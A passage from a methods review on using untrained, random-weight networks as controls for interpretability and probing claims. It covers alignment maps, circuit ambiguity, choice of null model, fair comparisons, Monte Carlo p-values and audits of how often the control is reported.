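Distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger and colleagues, keeps the network's weights frozen and trains the map by gradient descent to make the network's output after each swap match the algorithm's. Researchers often conclude from high IIA on new swaps that the network implements the algorithm, but the map was trained on the algorithm's outputs and could have learned to compute part of the algorithm itself.

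### What an unrestricted map can do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an unrestricted map can align a network with any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
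- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof turns the map into a kind of lookup table. Each activation vector identifies the input that produced it, so the map can give every input a unique code and store that code in each of its new numbers. Any one of these numbers is then enough to calculate every variable in the algorithm. A swap usually creates a mixture of codes that no ordinary input produces. The reverse map can send this mixture to any unused activation vector, including one that makes the network give the algorithm's output.

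Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. But an untrained network normally fails the fifth assumption because it doesn't solve the task, so the evidence that untrained networks can be aligned with algorithms comes from experiments.

### Near-perfect scores on untrained networks

The first experiment used the equality task above, with each item a vector of four numbers, and a network with three layers of 16 units. When Sutter and colleagues left the network's weights random and used their most complex map, IIA exceeded 80%. This was the best of five runs, so a typical run may have scored lower. As they trained the network, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores.

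A flexible map did not succeed with every algorithm. One candidate copied the first item and did everything else in a final step, and its IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, even on the trained network. Further tests suggested that the map was too small, since the activations did seem to identify the first item. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but gradient descent may not find it.

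The second experiment used language models and indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues applied this algorithm to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights.

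With a complex map, IIA was perfect for randomly initialized models of every size. It was lower for the fully trained 31-million and 70-million models, which had never learned the task. For the 410-million model, the score depended on the map and the stage of training:

| Map | Early in training | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Low, roughly following the model's own accuracy | Nearly perfect |
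| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Below perfect | Perfect |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | Mostly near-perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 | Nearly perfect |
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect, even with random weights | Nearly perfect |

The model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. IIA with the eight-layer map therefore does not show whether the model has been trained. The map needed for a high score becomes simpler as training proceeds, which is more informative. As in the Collatz experiment, fitting a more powerful model can hide a difference that is visible with a simpler one.

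A network can fail the task and still have a high IIA. If the researcher swaps nothing, the reverse map undoes the map exactly and the network's output is unchanged. An untrained Pythia therefore still fails on ordinary sentences, even if every swap gives the algorithm's answer. A network that implemented the algorithm would do well with and without swaps, so an IIA far above the network's ordinary accuracy suggests that the map is solving the task. Sutter and colleagues report that even linear maps sometimes produced an IIA above the model's own accuracy.

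The near-perfect scores also depended on using the same names to fit and test the map. IIA was low when the two sets of sentences shared no names, so the map had probably memorized how to handle particular names. A map that works on new names in a trained model, but not in its random copy, would be much better evidence that training had created the variable.

### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. A linear map can rotate the activations, but it can't store a separate answer for every combination of inputs. In the Pythia experiment, IIA with a linear map rose as the model learned the task, as a useful measure of learning should. The theorem does not apply to linear maps, so a high score with one is informative.

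This restriction assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace, such as a line or a plane in activation space. A linear map may miss a variable stored in another way. On the trained equality network, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, while nonlinear maps did well at all three. IIA alone cannot show whether the third layer holds the two equality results in a nonlinear form or holds mainly the final answer, which the nonlinear map then uses to help rebuild the behaviour.

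Sutter and colleagues cite several findings against the linear assumption: language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, and recurrent networks use nonlinear representations for some sequence tasks. The recurrent networks are a more serious problem for the assumption than the circle and helix. A linear map can isolate the plane that contains a circle and swap the whole plane at once. It would fail only if the researcher assigned too few dimensions to the variable, or if other variables used the same plane.

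A random-weight control is still necessary even with a linear map. Sutter and colleagues note that earlier studies by Geiger and colleagues and by Arora and colleagues sometimes found above-chance scores on random models. Arora and colleagues also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control for probe memorization to causal methods. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to choose how complex a map should be, and researchers had never settled that question for probes either. A practical response is to fit the same series of maps to the trained and random networks and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for each, because the score from a single map can make the benefit of training look large or negligible.

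### Many explanations of one small network

In circuit analysis, researchers often look first for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour by itself, and then work out what each of the circuit's components computes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether this gives a unique explanation. They used networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

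Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons and was trained to compute XOR. They removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. The circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each in which every neuron acted as a logic gate, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from algorithms instead of circuits, testing just two ways of building XOR from simpler gates. Both reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, with a combined 159 different assignments of gates to neurons.

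The count of 45,500 interpretations overstates the disagreement, because many of them differ only on combinations of signals that ordinary inputs never produce. In one circuit from another XOR network, a neuron receives two signals that Méloux and colleagues interpret as "not both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1". They can label that neuron as an OR gate or as a copy of the first signal. The two labels agree on every ordinary input, because the first signal is on whenever the second is. A swap could turn the first signal off and the second on, which would show which label is right. The 159 assignments are stronger evidence of ambiguity because they had already passed a test based on swaps.

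As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of assignments found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one such assignment. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

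These counts all come from trained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Méloux and colleagues also found many incompatible explanations for random networks. This is plausible because a circuit's error measures how often it disagrees with the full network, whether or not the network does anything useful. A random network with two binary inputs and a yes-or-no output computes some logic gate, so it can have perfect circuits too. A perfect circuit is therefore not, by itself, evidence that training built a mechanism.

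Comparing trained and random networks can't resolve the ambiguity within the trained network. Even if random networks had no valid explanations, a researcher would still have to choose among the 159 assignments in the trained XOR network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes such ambiguity partly to redundant pathways, each of which can produce the behaviour. It recommends more targeted interventions to tell these pathways apart.

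Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control a network. Physicists, for example, use two different formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. This standard is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a trained model, but it offers less support for the maps fitted to random Pythia models, because the map may be supplying much of the control. Successful control is also not enough to show that training produced a particular algorithm.

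### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for whether a proposed circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on that circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. They applied these tests to six published circuits. Circuits that researchers had built into a model met the ideal criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

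Some of the tests compare the proposed circuit with circuits drawn at random from the same model. For example, if 40 of 100 random circuits preserved the behaviour equally well, the proposed one would hardly be special. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this work the closest existing version of the testing it recommends.

Comparing a circuit with random circuits in the same trained model tests whether the researchers chose the right components. It doesn't isolate what training contributed, because the random circuits also have trained weights. A circuit could easily beat them because the architecture makes certain connections important even before training. To test what training contributed, researchers would have to run the same circuit search on an untrained copy of the model and compare the results.

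### Random transformers with trained inputs and outputs

An alignment map is one way to get useful behaviour from a frozen random network, and training its input and output layers is another. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embedding layers, which turn tokens into vectors and final vectors back into tokens, and kept the random weights in all the layers between them. The resulting models could do modular arithmetic, add decimal numbers, check whether parentheses balance, recall associated items and generate text with some of the properties of natural language.

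The frozen layers must contribute to these results, because the embeddings alone cannot combine two numbers. Each number's embedding is the same whatever number it is added to. Random attention and nonlinear functions provide many possible combinations, and training can produce embeddings that use them. But these models are not random-weight controls, because training on the task's answers shaped both their inputs and their outputs.

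The theoretical limits on random features described earlier apply when the features don't depend on the target and only a readout is trained. Training the input embeddings makes the features that reach the readout depend on the target, so success in this setting doesn't contradict those limits. It is also little evidence of how well a probe would do on an ordinary random transformer.

Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, tested whether layers pretrained on text work better than random ones for tasks without text. The study froze layers from the language model Gemma 4 31B and trained small input and output parts for these tasks. The control was a frozen six-layer transformer with the same width and number of attention heads but random weights. The table gives the share of wrong bits on sequences of length 30, where guessing gives 0.5.

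| Task | Random transformer (two draws) | Pretrained Gemma layers |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a string of bits | 0.283 and 0.308 | 0.181 |
| Add binary numbers | 0.380 and 0.379 | 0.209 |
| Rule 90 (each cell becomes the XOR of its two neighbours) | 0.474 and 0.493 | 0.252 |

On copying, the random transformer achieves about 64% of Gemma's improvement over guessing, compared with 41% on addition and 7% on Rule 90. Pretraining therefore helps on all three tasks, but on copying the fitted parts and the random architecture account for most of the improvement. Zhong and Andreas's random transformers did much better at addition, but the two studies used different input formats, architectures and trained parts, so the scores do not contradict each other.

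The largest gap was on a simulated robot task that involves moving cubes. Over three runs each, frozen Gemma layer 26 averaged a 60.2% success rate, and a copy of that layer with random weights averaged 0.9%. However, one of the pretrained runs collapsed to 0%, while the other two peaked at 96% and 88%. Layer 24 gave more consistent results, with an average of 42.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The random copy is also a fair comparison for layer 24, because layers 24 and 26 have the same shape.

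Random weights can also fail for reasons unrelated to the lack of training. Gemma does not divide its attention scores by the usual constant, which could make attention behave badly when the weights are random. Bektursun tested this with a random layer that used standard scaling, and it scored 0%. That control had only one run, but it makes the scaling an unlikely explanation for a gap of 40 to 60 points. The study has a single author and few runs per condition, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

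Bektursun also compared the frozen Gemma layers with a small transformer of 6.4 million weights trained from scratch. The small transformer had an error of 0.44 on a task that required recalling stored items, against 0.05 for Gemma, but it matched or beat the Gemma layers on some tasks, including copying. A large advantage over random frozen layers therefore does not always mean that pretrained layers are the best way to solve the task.

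In all these experiments, the alignment map, the embeddings, or the input and output parts were fitted using the correct answers. Describing the result as the performance of a random network would credit the frozen weights with what the fitted part learned. The number of fitted weights is a poor measure of how much that part learned. Bektursun needed only 113,000 trained weights for the bit-string tasks, but a small fitted part can hold the whole solution to a simple task. For example, if a task depends on one token, trained embeddings could store the answer and residual connections could carry it past the random layers.

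Researchers can measure how much the fitted part contributes by training it the same way without the frozen layers, as Bui and colleagues did with RAP-GNN's input layer. To measure what pretraining adds, researchers should fit the same parts to the pretrained layers and to several copies with random weights, using the same data and number of training steps.

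## Choosing the right random-weight control for a claim

A claim about learning may concern a whole network, one layer, individual neurons or one stage of training. A control can test only the importance of what it removes, so each of these claims needs a different control. The comparison must also be fair and include enough random draws to show how much untrained scores vary.

### What each null model removes

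*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* advises researchers to report which null model they used, because different null models test different hypotheses. The table lists eight null models.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialization | The architecture and the usual distribution of starting weights | Everything learned | Training raised the score |
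| Step-0 checkpoint | The architecture and this network's own starting weights | Everything learned | Training raised this network's score |
| Norm-matched re-randomization | The architecture and the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | The pattern of the trained weights | The learned pattern matters, not just the size of the weights |
| Permuted trained weights | The architecture and every trained weight value | Which connection has which value | The arrangement matters, not just the set of values |
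| Random blocks with trained embeddings | The architecture and the learned embeddings | What the layers above the embeddings learned | Those layers add something to the embeddings |
| Re-initialization of one block | Everything learned in the other blocks | What that block learned | Training that block mattered |
| Random rotation of activations | All the information in a layer and the distances between inputs | The role of each neuron | Individual neurons are meaningful |
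| Partly trained checkpoint | The architecture and early learning | Later learning | Later training raised the score |

Fresh initialization is the natural choice for a claim that training mattered. A researcher can make as many fresh copies as needed, whereas each training run has only one step-0 checkpoint. But with a step-0 checkpoint, the researcher doesn't have to guess how the developers drew the starting weights. A researcher with several training runs can also compare each trained network with its own starting point, which may cancel some of the variation caused by random starting weights.

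### The size and arrangement of the weights

Training changes both the size of a network's weights and their pattern, and norm-matched re-randomization helps separate the two. Suppose a probe scores 0.70 on freshly initialized networks, 0.76 on norm-matched ones and 0.80 on the trained network. The change in size then accounts for roughly 0.06 of the gain and the change in pattern for the other 0.04. Using only the norm-matched control would show a gain of 0.04, which understates the full gain of 0.10 from training.

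The same separation helps explain why pretrained weights are a good starting point for further training. Raghu and colleagues found that the scale of the pretrained weights was enough to speed up learning on medical images. But *Targeted transfer learning to improve performance in small medical physics datasets* (2019) found that pretrained weights did significantly better than norm-matched random ones, and concluded that networks reuse learned features when the new dataset is small. Both studies trained the networks further, so their results don't show what a probe would find in frozen ones.

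Permuting the trained weights is useful when the original initialization is unknown. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (2023) tested how well 19 trained audio networks, nine of them built by other groups, predicted the fMRI responses of 28 people to 165 everyday sounds. As a control, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues shuffled the weights within each stage of each network. Every shuffled network predicted the responses worse than its trained version, and none beat a handcrafted model of auditory filters. Shuffled networks still did fairly well on responses that depend mainly on a sound's frequency, which the input format and convolution make easy to read out with any weights.

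Shuffling a network's weights stops it from performing its task, whereas reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's function exactly the same. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), which tests whether the language model Claude can work out a small network's task from its weights, uses this reordering as a control. The reordered networks' outputs differed from the originals' by less than 0.00001 on 4,096 random inputs, so a correct reading of the weights should stay the same after reordering.

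### One layer, one neuron or one stage of training

Resetting a layer to its own starting weights can give a very different result from drawing new random ones. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tried both on a network with three hidden layers trained to recognize handwritten digits. They changed one layer at a time and did not retrain the rest. New random weights in any layer reduced accuracy to chance. When they restored a layer's own starting weights instead, the network still did well unless that layer was the first.

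The later layers seem to have worked as random projections to which the rest of the network had adapted. Restoring a layer's step-0 weights preserved that fit, but drawing new weights broke it. A collapse in performance after drawing new weights is therefore weak evidence that the layer had learned anything. To test whether training a layer mattered, a researcher should restore its step-0 weights, or draw new weights and refit the probe.

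Networks with residual connections tolerate both changes better, because much of the signal bypasses the altered block. On ImageNet, resetting one residual block of a 152-layer ResNet raised the error rate from 31.7% to 32.4% on average. But in a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, resetting all the tolerant layers together gave poor results. Each block can therefore seem dispensable when tested alone, even if the network needs most of them.

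A random rotation is a useful control for claims about single neurons but useless for most linear probes. A rotation *R* turns the activations *h* into *Rh*. A probe with weights *w* on the original activations has an exact counterpart with weights *Rw* on the rotated ones:

(*Rw*)·(*Rh*) = *w*·*h*

The rotated weights also have the same length as the originals, so the ridge penalty is the same for both probes and their scores are identical. But rotation does change individual neurons. If one neuron tracks sentiment and another tracks tense, rotating them by 45 degrees makes both respond to a mixture of the two. *The Signs Were Always There* searches for features in individual dimensions, so repeating its search on rotated activations would test whether those dimensions are special.

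Partly trained checkpoints show when a property appears. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 checkpoints with fMRI recordings of people reading. The match improved until the model had seen about a billion tokens, one hundredth of the full training run, and then levelled off. The fully trained model clearly outperformed an untrained copy, but comparing only those two would not have shown that the last 99% of training added no measurable improvement.

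Choosing a checkpoint because it has a large gain over random weights creates a bias. Jeon and colleagues tracked the gain of their own EEG model during pretraining. On Alzheimer's detection, the gain peaked at 0.127 after 25,000 steps and fell to 0.036 by 40,000 steps. On an imagined-movement task, it peaked after 5,000 steps. If researchers pick the best checkpoint on one task, they need to confirm the gain on another.

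### What makes a comparison unfair

A fair comparison uses two networks that differ only in their weights. The most common problem is probably the choice of layer. If a researcher reports the best of twelve layers for the trained network but only the last layer for the untrained one, the trained network has twelve chances of a lucky score. Both networks should go through the same selection on validation data. Tuckute and colleagues did this with their shuffled networks, so the choice among many stages could not explain the trained networks' lead.

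Even a fair rule for selecting layers can give unstable results. In Jeon and colleagues' study, the gain from pretraining the LUNA model on Alzheimer's detection was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another, because nearly tied validation scores led the rule to select different layers. Plotting the scores of the pretrained and random-weight networks at every layer makes this problem visible.

Representation size is easy to match with a random copy of the network, but harder with other baselines. Padding the smaller representation with zeros gives both probes the same number of weights, but doesn't make them equally easy to fit. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) added different blocks of features to a probe's input and compared each with a block of zeros. Random noise, shuffled data and even informative features lowered the score on new data by similar amounts. Researchers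 should therefore use validation data to tune the probe's regularization penalty separately for each representation.

The scale of the activations can also bias a probe. If an untrained network's activations are ten times smaller, the probe needs weights ten times larger to make the same predictions, which makes a ridge penalty a hundred times larger. Standardizing each network's features on the probe's training data removes this disadvantage.

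Networks with batch normalization store averages of their activations during training and use them to rescale new inputs. A freshly initialized copy has only placeholder values for these averages. Running some unlabelled data through the copy replaces the placeholders with averages of its own activations. Keeping the trained network's averages would make the control partly trained.

When researchers fine-tune both networks, a low learning rate shared by both can leave the random network undertrained and exaggerate the benefit of pretraining, because random weights usually need larger changes than pretrained ones. Jeon and colleagues therefore used a higher rate for random networks. But a rate can also be poorly suited to the pretrained network. LUNA's score on Alzheimer's detection ranged from 0.663 to 0.824 over three learning rates, while its random copy's score stayed close to 0.95. Choosing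 each network's rate on validation data, from the same list of options, is fairer than deciding in advance to use one rate for both or a higher rate for the random network.

### Weak initializations and leftover training

A badly initialized control can make training look far more important than it was. Hosseini and colleagues tested how well two untrained versions of GPT-2 predicted the same brain recordings. The version with the standard initialization from the Hugging Face software library performed well above chance. The other version, in which they drew all the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, scored about zero.

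The normalization layers most likely caused the failure. Their scaling factors normally start at 1, but in the version that failed they started near 0. Changing the standard deviation made little difference, and activity still reached the later layers. If this version were used as the control, training would seem to account for the model's entire score.

Hosseini and colleagues argue that standard initialization settings may contain useful biases that developers built in, so drawing all the weights from one distribution isolates the architecture's contribution. That may be reasonable for studying architecture, but the standard settings are the right control for what training added, because GPT-2's training starts from something close to them. In one experiment, *Same Fix, Different Weights* tests networks with both the software's default initialization and the one its training runs used.

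The opposite mistake is to leave trained weights in a network that is supposed to be untrained. A reset function may miss the embeddings, or a script may reload the pretrained weights afterwards. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept the trained embeddings on purpose in its experiment on place names. If they had been left in by accident, the same result would wrongly suggest that the architecture alone can locate cities.

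A simple check is to compare every weight matrix in the control with the corresponding trained one. None should match, apart from constants such as zeros and ones. Two untrained copies with different random seeds should also have different embeddings.

### How much of the score was there before training

The training increment is in the units of the score, so its importance is hard to judge without knowing what guessing would achieve. A useful companion is the measure used earlier to compare image benchmarks, the share of the above-chance score that an untrained network already reaches:

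share before training = (untrained mean − chance) / (trained score − chance)

Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time on a trained network and 76% on average on untrained copies, while guessing is right 50% of the time. The untrained copies account for 26 of the trained network's 30 points above guessing, or 87%, and training accounts for the remaining 13%. Without the control, readers might credit training with all 30 points.

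Training looks better when the same numbers are expressed as errors, which fall by one-sixth, from 24% to 20%. Both descriptions are correct. The share measures how much of the apparent success needed no training, but the reduction in errors may matter more to someone who wants to use the features.

The share becomes unstable when the trained score is close to chance, and it exceeds 100% when the untrained network does better. Uncertainty in the untrained mean also makes the share uncertain. If that mean could plausibly be between 0.73 and 0.79, the share could be between 77% and 97%. The share compares scores, not mechanisms, so 87% doesn't mean that the trained network gets 87% of its advantage over chance in the same way as a random one.

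### The Monte Carlo *p*-value

With several untrained copies, a researcher can test whether the trained network's score would be unusual among them. The method is to draw *B* random networks, run the complete analysis on each, and count how many score at least as high as the trained network:

*p* = (1 + number of untrained scores at or above the trained score) / (*B* + 1)

The null hypothesis is that the trained network is no different from another random draw. If so, it is equally likely to have any rank among the *B* + 1 networks, so its chance of coming first is 1/(*B* + 1). The added 1 in the numerator counts the trained network. Without it, the *p*-value could be zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that this is impossible for a true permutation test, and that leaving out the 1 usually understates *p* by about 1/*B*.

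In the example above, if none of 20 untrained copies reaches 0.80, *p* is 1/21, or 0.048. If one copy reaches it, *p* is 2/21, or 0.095. With only five copies, *p* can't be lower than 1/6, or 0.17, however large the trained network's lead is. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 copies. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* notes that with 19, 99 or 999 draws, a test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of exactly 5%.

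The lower limit also makes very small *p*-values hard to compare. Jeon and colleagues refitted their band-power probe for emotion on shuffled labels 500 times, and no shuffled fit reached the real score. This gives *p* = 0.002, but a much larger difference between the real and shuffled scores would have given the same value, so researchers also need to report the size of the difference.

The test accounts only for uncertainty from the random weights. Zare ran three untrained copies of the REVE model on the seizure data but reported no significance test for that comparison, because the same patients recur for every copy and the training sets overlap. Running twenty more copies would give a better estimate of how random weights perform on those patients, but not of how they perform on new patients.

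Testing many layers also produces false positives. If a researcher tests twelve layers at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%. One solution is to compare the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each untrained copy, using the same rule to select each.

### How many draws to use

To measure how much a single random draw can mislead, Jeon and colleagues compared two independent draws of the same untrained encoder in 18 cases. The scores differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115. In the most extreme case, the encoder scored about 0.86 with one draw and 0.74 with the other. A trained network scoring 0.90 would appear to have gained either 0.04 or 0.16 from training, depending on which draw was the control.

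If untrained scores are roughly normally distributed, an average difference of 0.030 between two draws implies a standard deviation of about 0.027. The standard error of the untrained mean is then 0.027 with one draw, 0.012 with five and 0.006 with 20. An increment of 0.04 is therefore hard to distinguish from chance with one draw but fairly clear with five.

The variation is sometimes smaller. Zare's three untrained copies of REVE scored between 0.687 and 0.696 on seizures, about 0.10 below the pretrained network. Three draws are plenty to show a gap that large on those patients. A sensible approach is to start with about five draws, look at the spread, and add more if the gap is small or the paper needs a formal test.

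More draws won't necessarily make a result significant. With a standard deviation of 0.027, about 7% of untrained copies would score 0.04 or more above their mean, so *p* would settle near 0.07 even with 1,000 draws. Those draws would give a very precise mean for the untrained scores, but one trained network at 0.80 would still not be unusual among them. To show that training raises the score on average, a researcher needs several training runs as well as several untrained copies.

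### Reading ties and significant differences

A non-significant difference doesn't show that trained and untrained networks are equal, because the test may have been too weak to detect one. With five untrained copies, the difference wouldn't be significant even if the trained network scored 0.99 and every untrained copy scored 0.50.

Researchers who want to support a claim of equality should decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, then check whether a confidence interval for the increment lies within that range. If the smallest useful gain is 0.02 and the measured increment is 0.01, an interval from −0.01 to 0.015 would be good evidence that training made no useful difference on this probe. An interval from −0.03 to 0.05 would be consistent with both a useful gain and a loss.

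A significant difference shows only that training affected the score. Training may have made one concept easier to read, removed irrelevant information, or merely rescaled the activations. The norm-matched and simple-feature controls can rule out some of these explanations. A significant gain can also be too small to matter, like the 0.7 points that training added to the *Deep Graph Infomax* encoder's score on Reddit posts.

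### Ceilings and learning curves

When an untrained network scores close to perfect, training has little room to improve it, so the task can't show much about what pretraining adds. On Alzheimer's detection, Jeon and colleagues report AUCs of 0.958 for the untrained LuMamba and 0.981 for the pretrained one, with layers selected on test data. The task is easy enough that band power alone reached AUCs between 0.951 and 0.985.

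When accuracy is close to 100%, error rates sometimes show a difference more clearly. In the particle-track study, training raised the PointNet's accuracy on magnesium data by only 0.19 percentage points but removed about 95% of its errors. Whether such a gain matters depends on the application, and a harder task would usually be more informative.

Fitting the probe on less data is another way to avoid the ceiling. The researcher fits both probes on, say, 1%, 10% and 100% of the labelled examples, using the same examples for both networks. The curves show how many labels the untrained network needs to match the trained one. In Zhang and Bowman's study, a part-of-speech probe on the trained LSTM did better with 1% of the labels than one on the untrained LSTM did with all of them, so training had reduced the need for labels more than a hundredfold.

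Learning curves need repeated runs too, because small samples of labels vary a lot. For the CBraMod model on Alzheimer's detection, Jeon and colleagues found gains from pretraining of 0.136 with 10% of the labels, 0.052 with 25%, 0.083 with 50% and 0.185 with all of them. The standard deviation at 10% was 0.067, and the whole curve used a single draw of random weights. The curve's irregular shape is therefore poor evidence that pretraining helps more or less at any particular number of labels.

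### Whether random weights are too easy or too artificial a null

Earlier sections show that many published probe scores fail to beat a random-weight control. The control is therefore useful despite the objection that any successful training should beat it. Untrained networks can also help identify a bad benchmark. Hosseini and colleagues found that both of their untrained GPT-2 models predicted people's reading times well above chance, including the one that predicted no brain activity. They concluded that scores on this benchmark probably didn't depend on how the models represented language, and moved those results to a supplement.

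Beating a weak control proves little. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) compared a network wired like a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons in a brain, with a randomly wired one. The random network's loss was 0.184 higher after five training steps when both started from an existing checkpoint, but the difference disappeared when both started from the same fresh initialization. The connectome network still had slightly lower activity, but this advantage also disappeared when the random wiring gave each neuron the same number of connections as in the connectome. The original advantage was therefore poor evidence that the brain's specific wiring mattered.

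Adding a series of stricter controls is a better response to this problem than dropping the random one. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) calls the choice of null model one of the most consequential decisions in its study of 141 hypotheses. Its weakest control shuffles each feature across genes. A stricter one shuffles the labels of gene pairs only among pairs with similar levels of joint activity and similar numbers of connections. In the strictest test, a result must exceed the 95th percentile of every type of control.

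Simple features can be a stricter control than an untrained network, and can explain the untrained network's score. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, for example, position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of the variation in brain activity that an untrained GPT-2 XL predicted. If a trained network beats its untrained copy but not these features, training has improved the score, but the result doesn't support a claim about language.

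The other objection is that random networks are too artificial, because nobody uses them and they may behave in ways that no useful network does. This is a serious concern for hybrids of trained and random layers, since the trained layers may receive inputs unlike any they received in training. It is much less convincing for a complete step-0 network, which is the same network before training and therefore the natural comparison for a claim about the effect of training.

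If the claim is that a particular kind of training mattered, the right control is a network trained differently, not one with random weights. Tuckute and colleagues found that networks trained to recognize speech in background noise predicted brain responses better than networks trained on speech in quiet. Both kinds had learned to recognize speech, which suggests that the noise made the difference. Comparison with an untrained network could have shown only that some kind of training helped.

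## How often the control is reported, what it changes and what it costs

No systematic survey seems to have counted how many papers on learned representations include an untrained network. There is a count for a simpler baseline, and several audits include comments on the papers they covered.

### Reporting rates

*NIPS* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) reviewed 121 papers on supervised learning from the 2017 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of these, 91% did not report an uninformed baseline, such as guessing, although 55% compared the new method with a state-of-the-art one. The review is old and did not count untrained networks, but it shows that researchers often leave out a baseline that takes almost no work to compute. Readers can often work out the score for guessing themselves, but not the score for an untrained network.

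Later audits all suggest that untrained baselines are rarely reported. Khanna and colleagues describe their adoption in graph learning as limited, and Jeon and colleagues write that evaluations of EEG foundation models seldom include an untrained copy of the encoder. Rahbar says that papers on brain-imaging models often omit the untrained copy, the raw-input baseline or both, and gives two widely used fMRI models as examples. The BrainLM paper compares the model with ordinary classifiers fitted to brain connectivity, but not with an untrained BrainLM. The Brain-JEPA paper compares its model with BrainLM, again without an untrained copy. Jain, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Big Models, Small Gains*, knew of no earlier study that had used random-weight copies to test forecasting models as classifiers.

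None of these comments includes a percentage, and people who write audits have a reason to stress that a control is rare. In language-model probing, Belinkov found that some studies used majority baselines and others used randomized encoders, so practice in that field was at least mixed by 2021.

A survey of how often papers report this control would have to record which parts of each baseline were random and which parts the researchers trained, because a search for the word "random" would not be enough. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* uses a set of random vectors as its random baseline. According to Zare, the EEG benchmark AdaBrain-Bench compares pretrained models with models trained from scratch, not with frozen untrained ones. *Simple Control Baselines for Evaluating Transfer Learning* (2022) recommends three baselines: guessing without the input, training from scratch,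 and training on a large amount of labelled data. A paper could therefore follow that advice in full without including an untrained network.

*Position* (2026) audited ten interpretability papers for whether they disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, not for whether they report this control. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a community guideline that would make randomization a minimum test, which a circuit explanation fails if it still holds under random weights or labels.

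### How often pretraining stayed ahead

The table lists results from audits that covered several models or datasets. Most rows use the study's own rule for deciding which network is ahead. Zare's five comparisons have no common rule, so the table uses Rahbar's threshold of 0.05 for them.

| Study | Comparisons | Pretrained ahead | Unclear | Untrained ahead | What counts as ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
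| Jeon and colleagues, frozen EEG models | 23 | 14 | 0 | 9 | Any difference in mean score |
| Jeon and colleagues, fine-tuned EEG models | 30 | 5 | 24 | 1 (trained from scratch) | More than twice the standard deviation across runs |
| Zare, frozen clinical EEG models | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | A gap of at least 0.05 |
| Rahbar, frozen brain-MRI models | 30 | 1 | 20 | 9 | A gap of at least 0.05 |
| Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, frozen time-series models | 183 | 127 | 3 | 53 | Any difference in mean accuracy |
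| Jain and colleagues, frozen forecasting models | 34 | 30 | 4 | 0 | 95% interval excludes zero |
| Khanna and colleagues, graph datasets | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | All the contrastive methods fall on the same side |

Jain and colleagues report the most consistent gains. They froze two forecasting models, Reverso and the much larger Chronos-Bolt, and used them to classify series from six datasets with 1%, 10% or all of the training labels. The gains from pretraining reached 23 percentage points. So many of them were reliable probably partly because the datasets are large. Each has between about 10,000 and 626,000 series, and even a gain of 1.2 points could be reliable. In Jeon and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, it was unclear whether a gain of 0.143 in AUC on a small Alzheimer's dataset was reliable.

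Even when pretraining beats the random-weight control, the gain can be a small part of the total score. On recordings of insect wingbeats, a copy of Reverso with random weights reached 55% to 69% accuracy, depending on the number of labels, and pretraining added 2 to 4.5 points. Simple statistics of the signal's amplitude reached only 21% to 26%, so much of the accuracy came from the untrained architecture. The pretrained features did worse than the best method without pretraining in 15 of 17 settings and tied in the other two.

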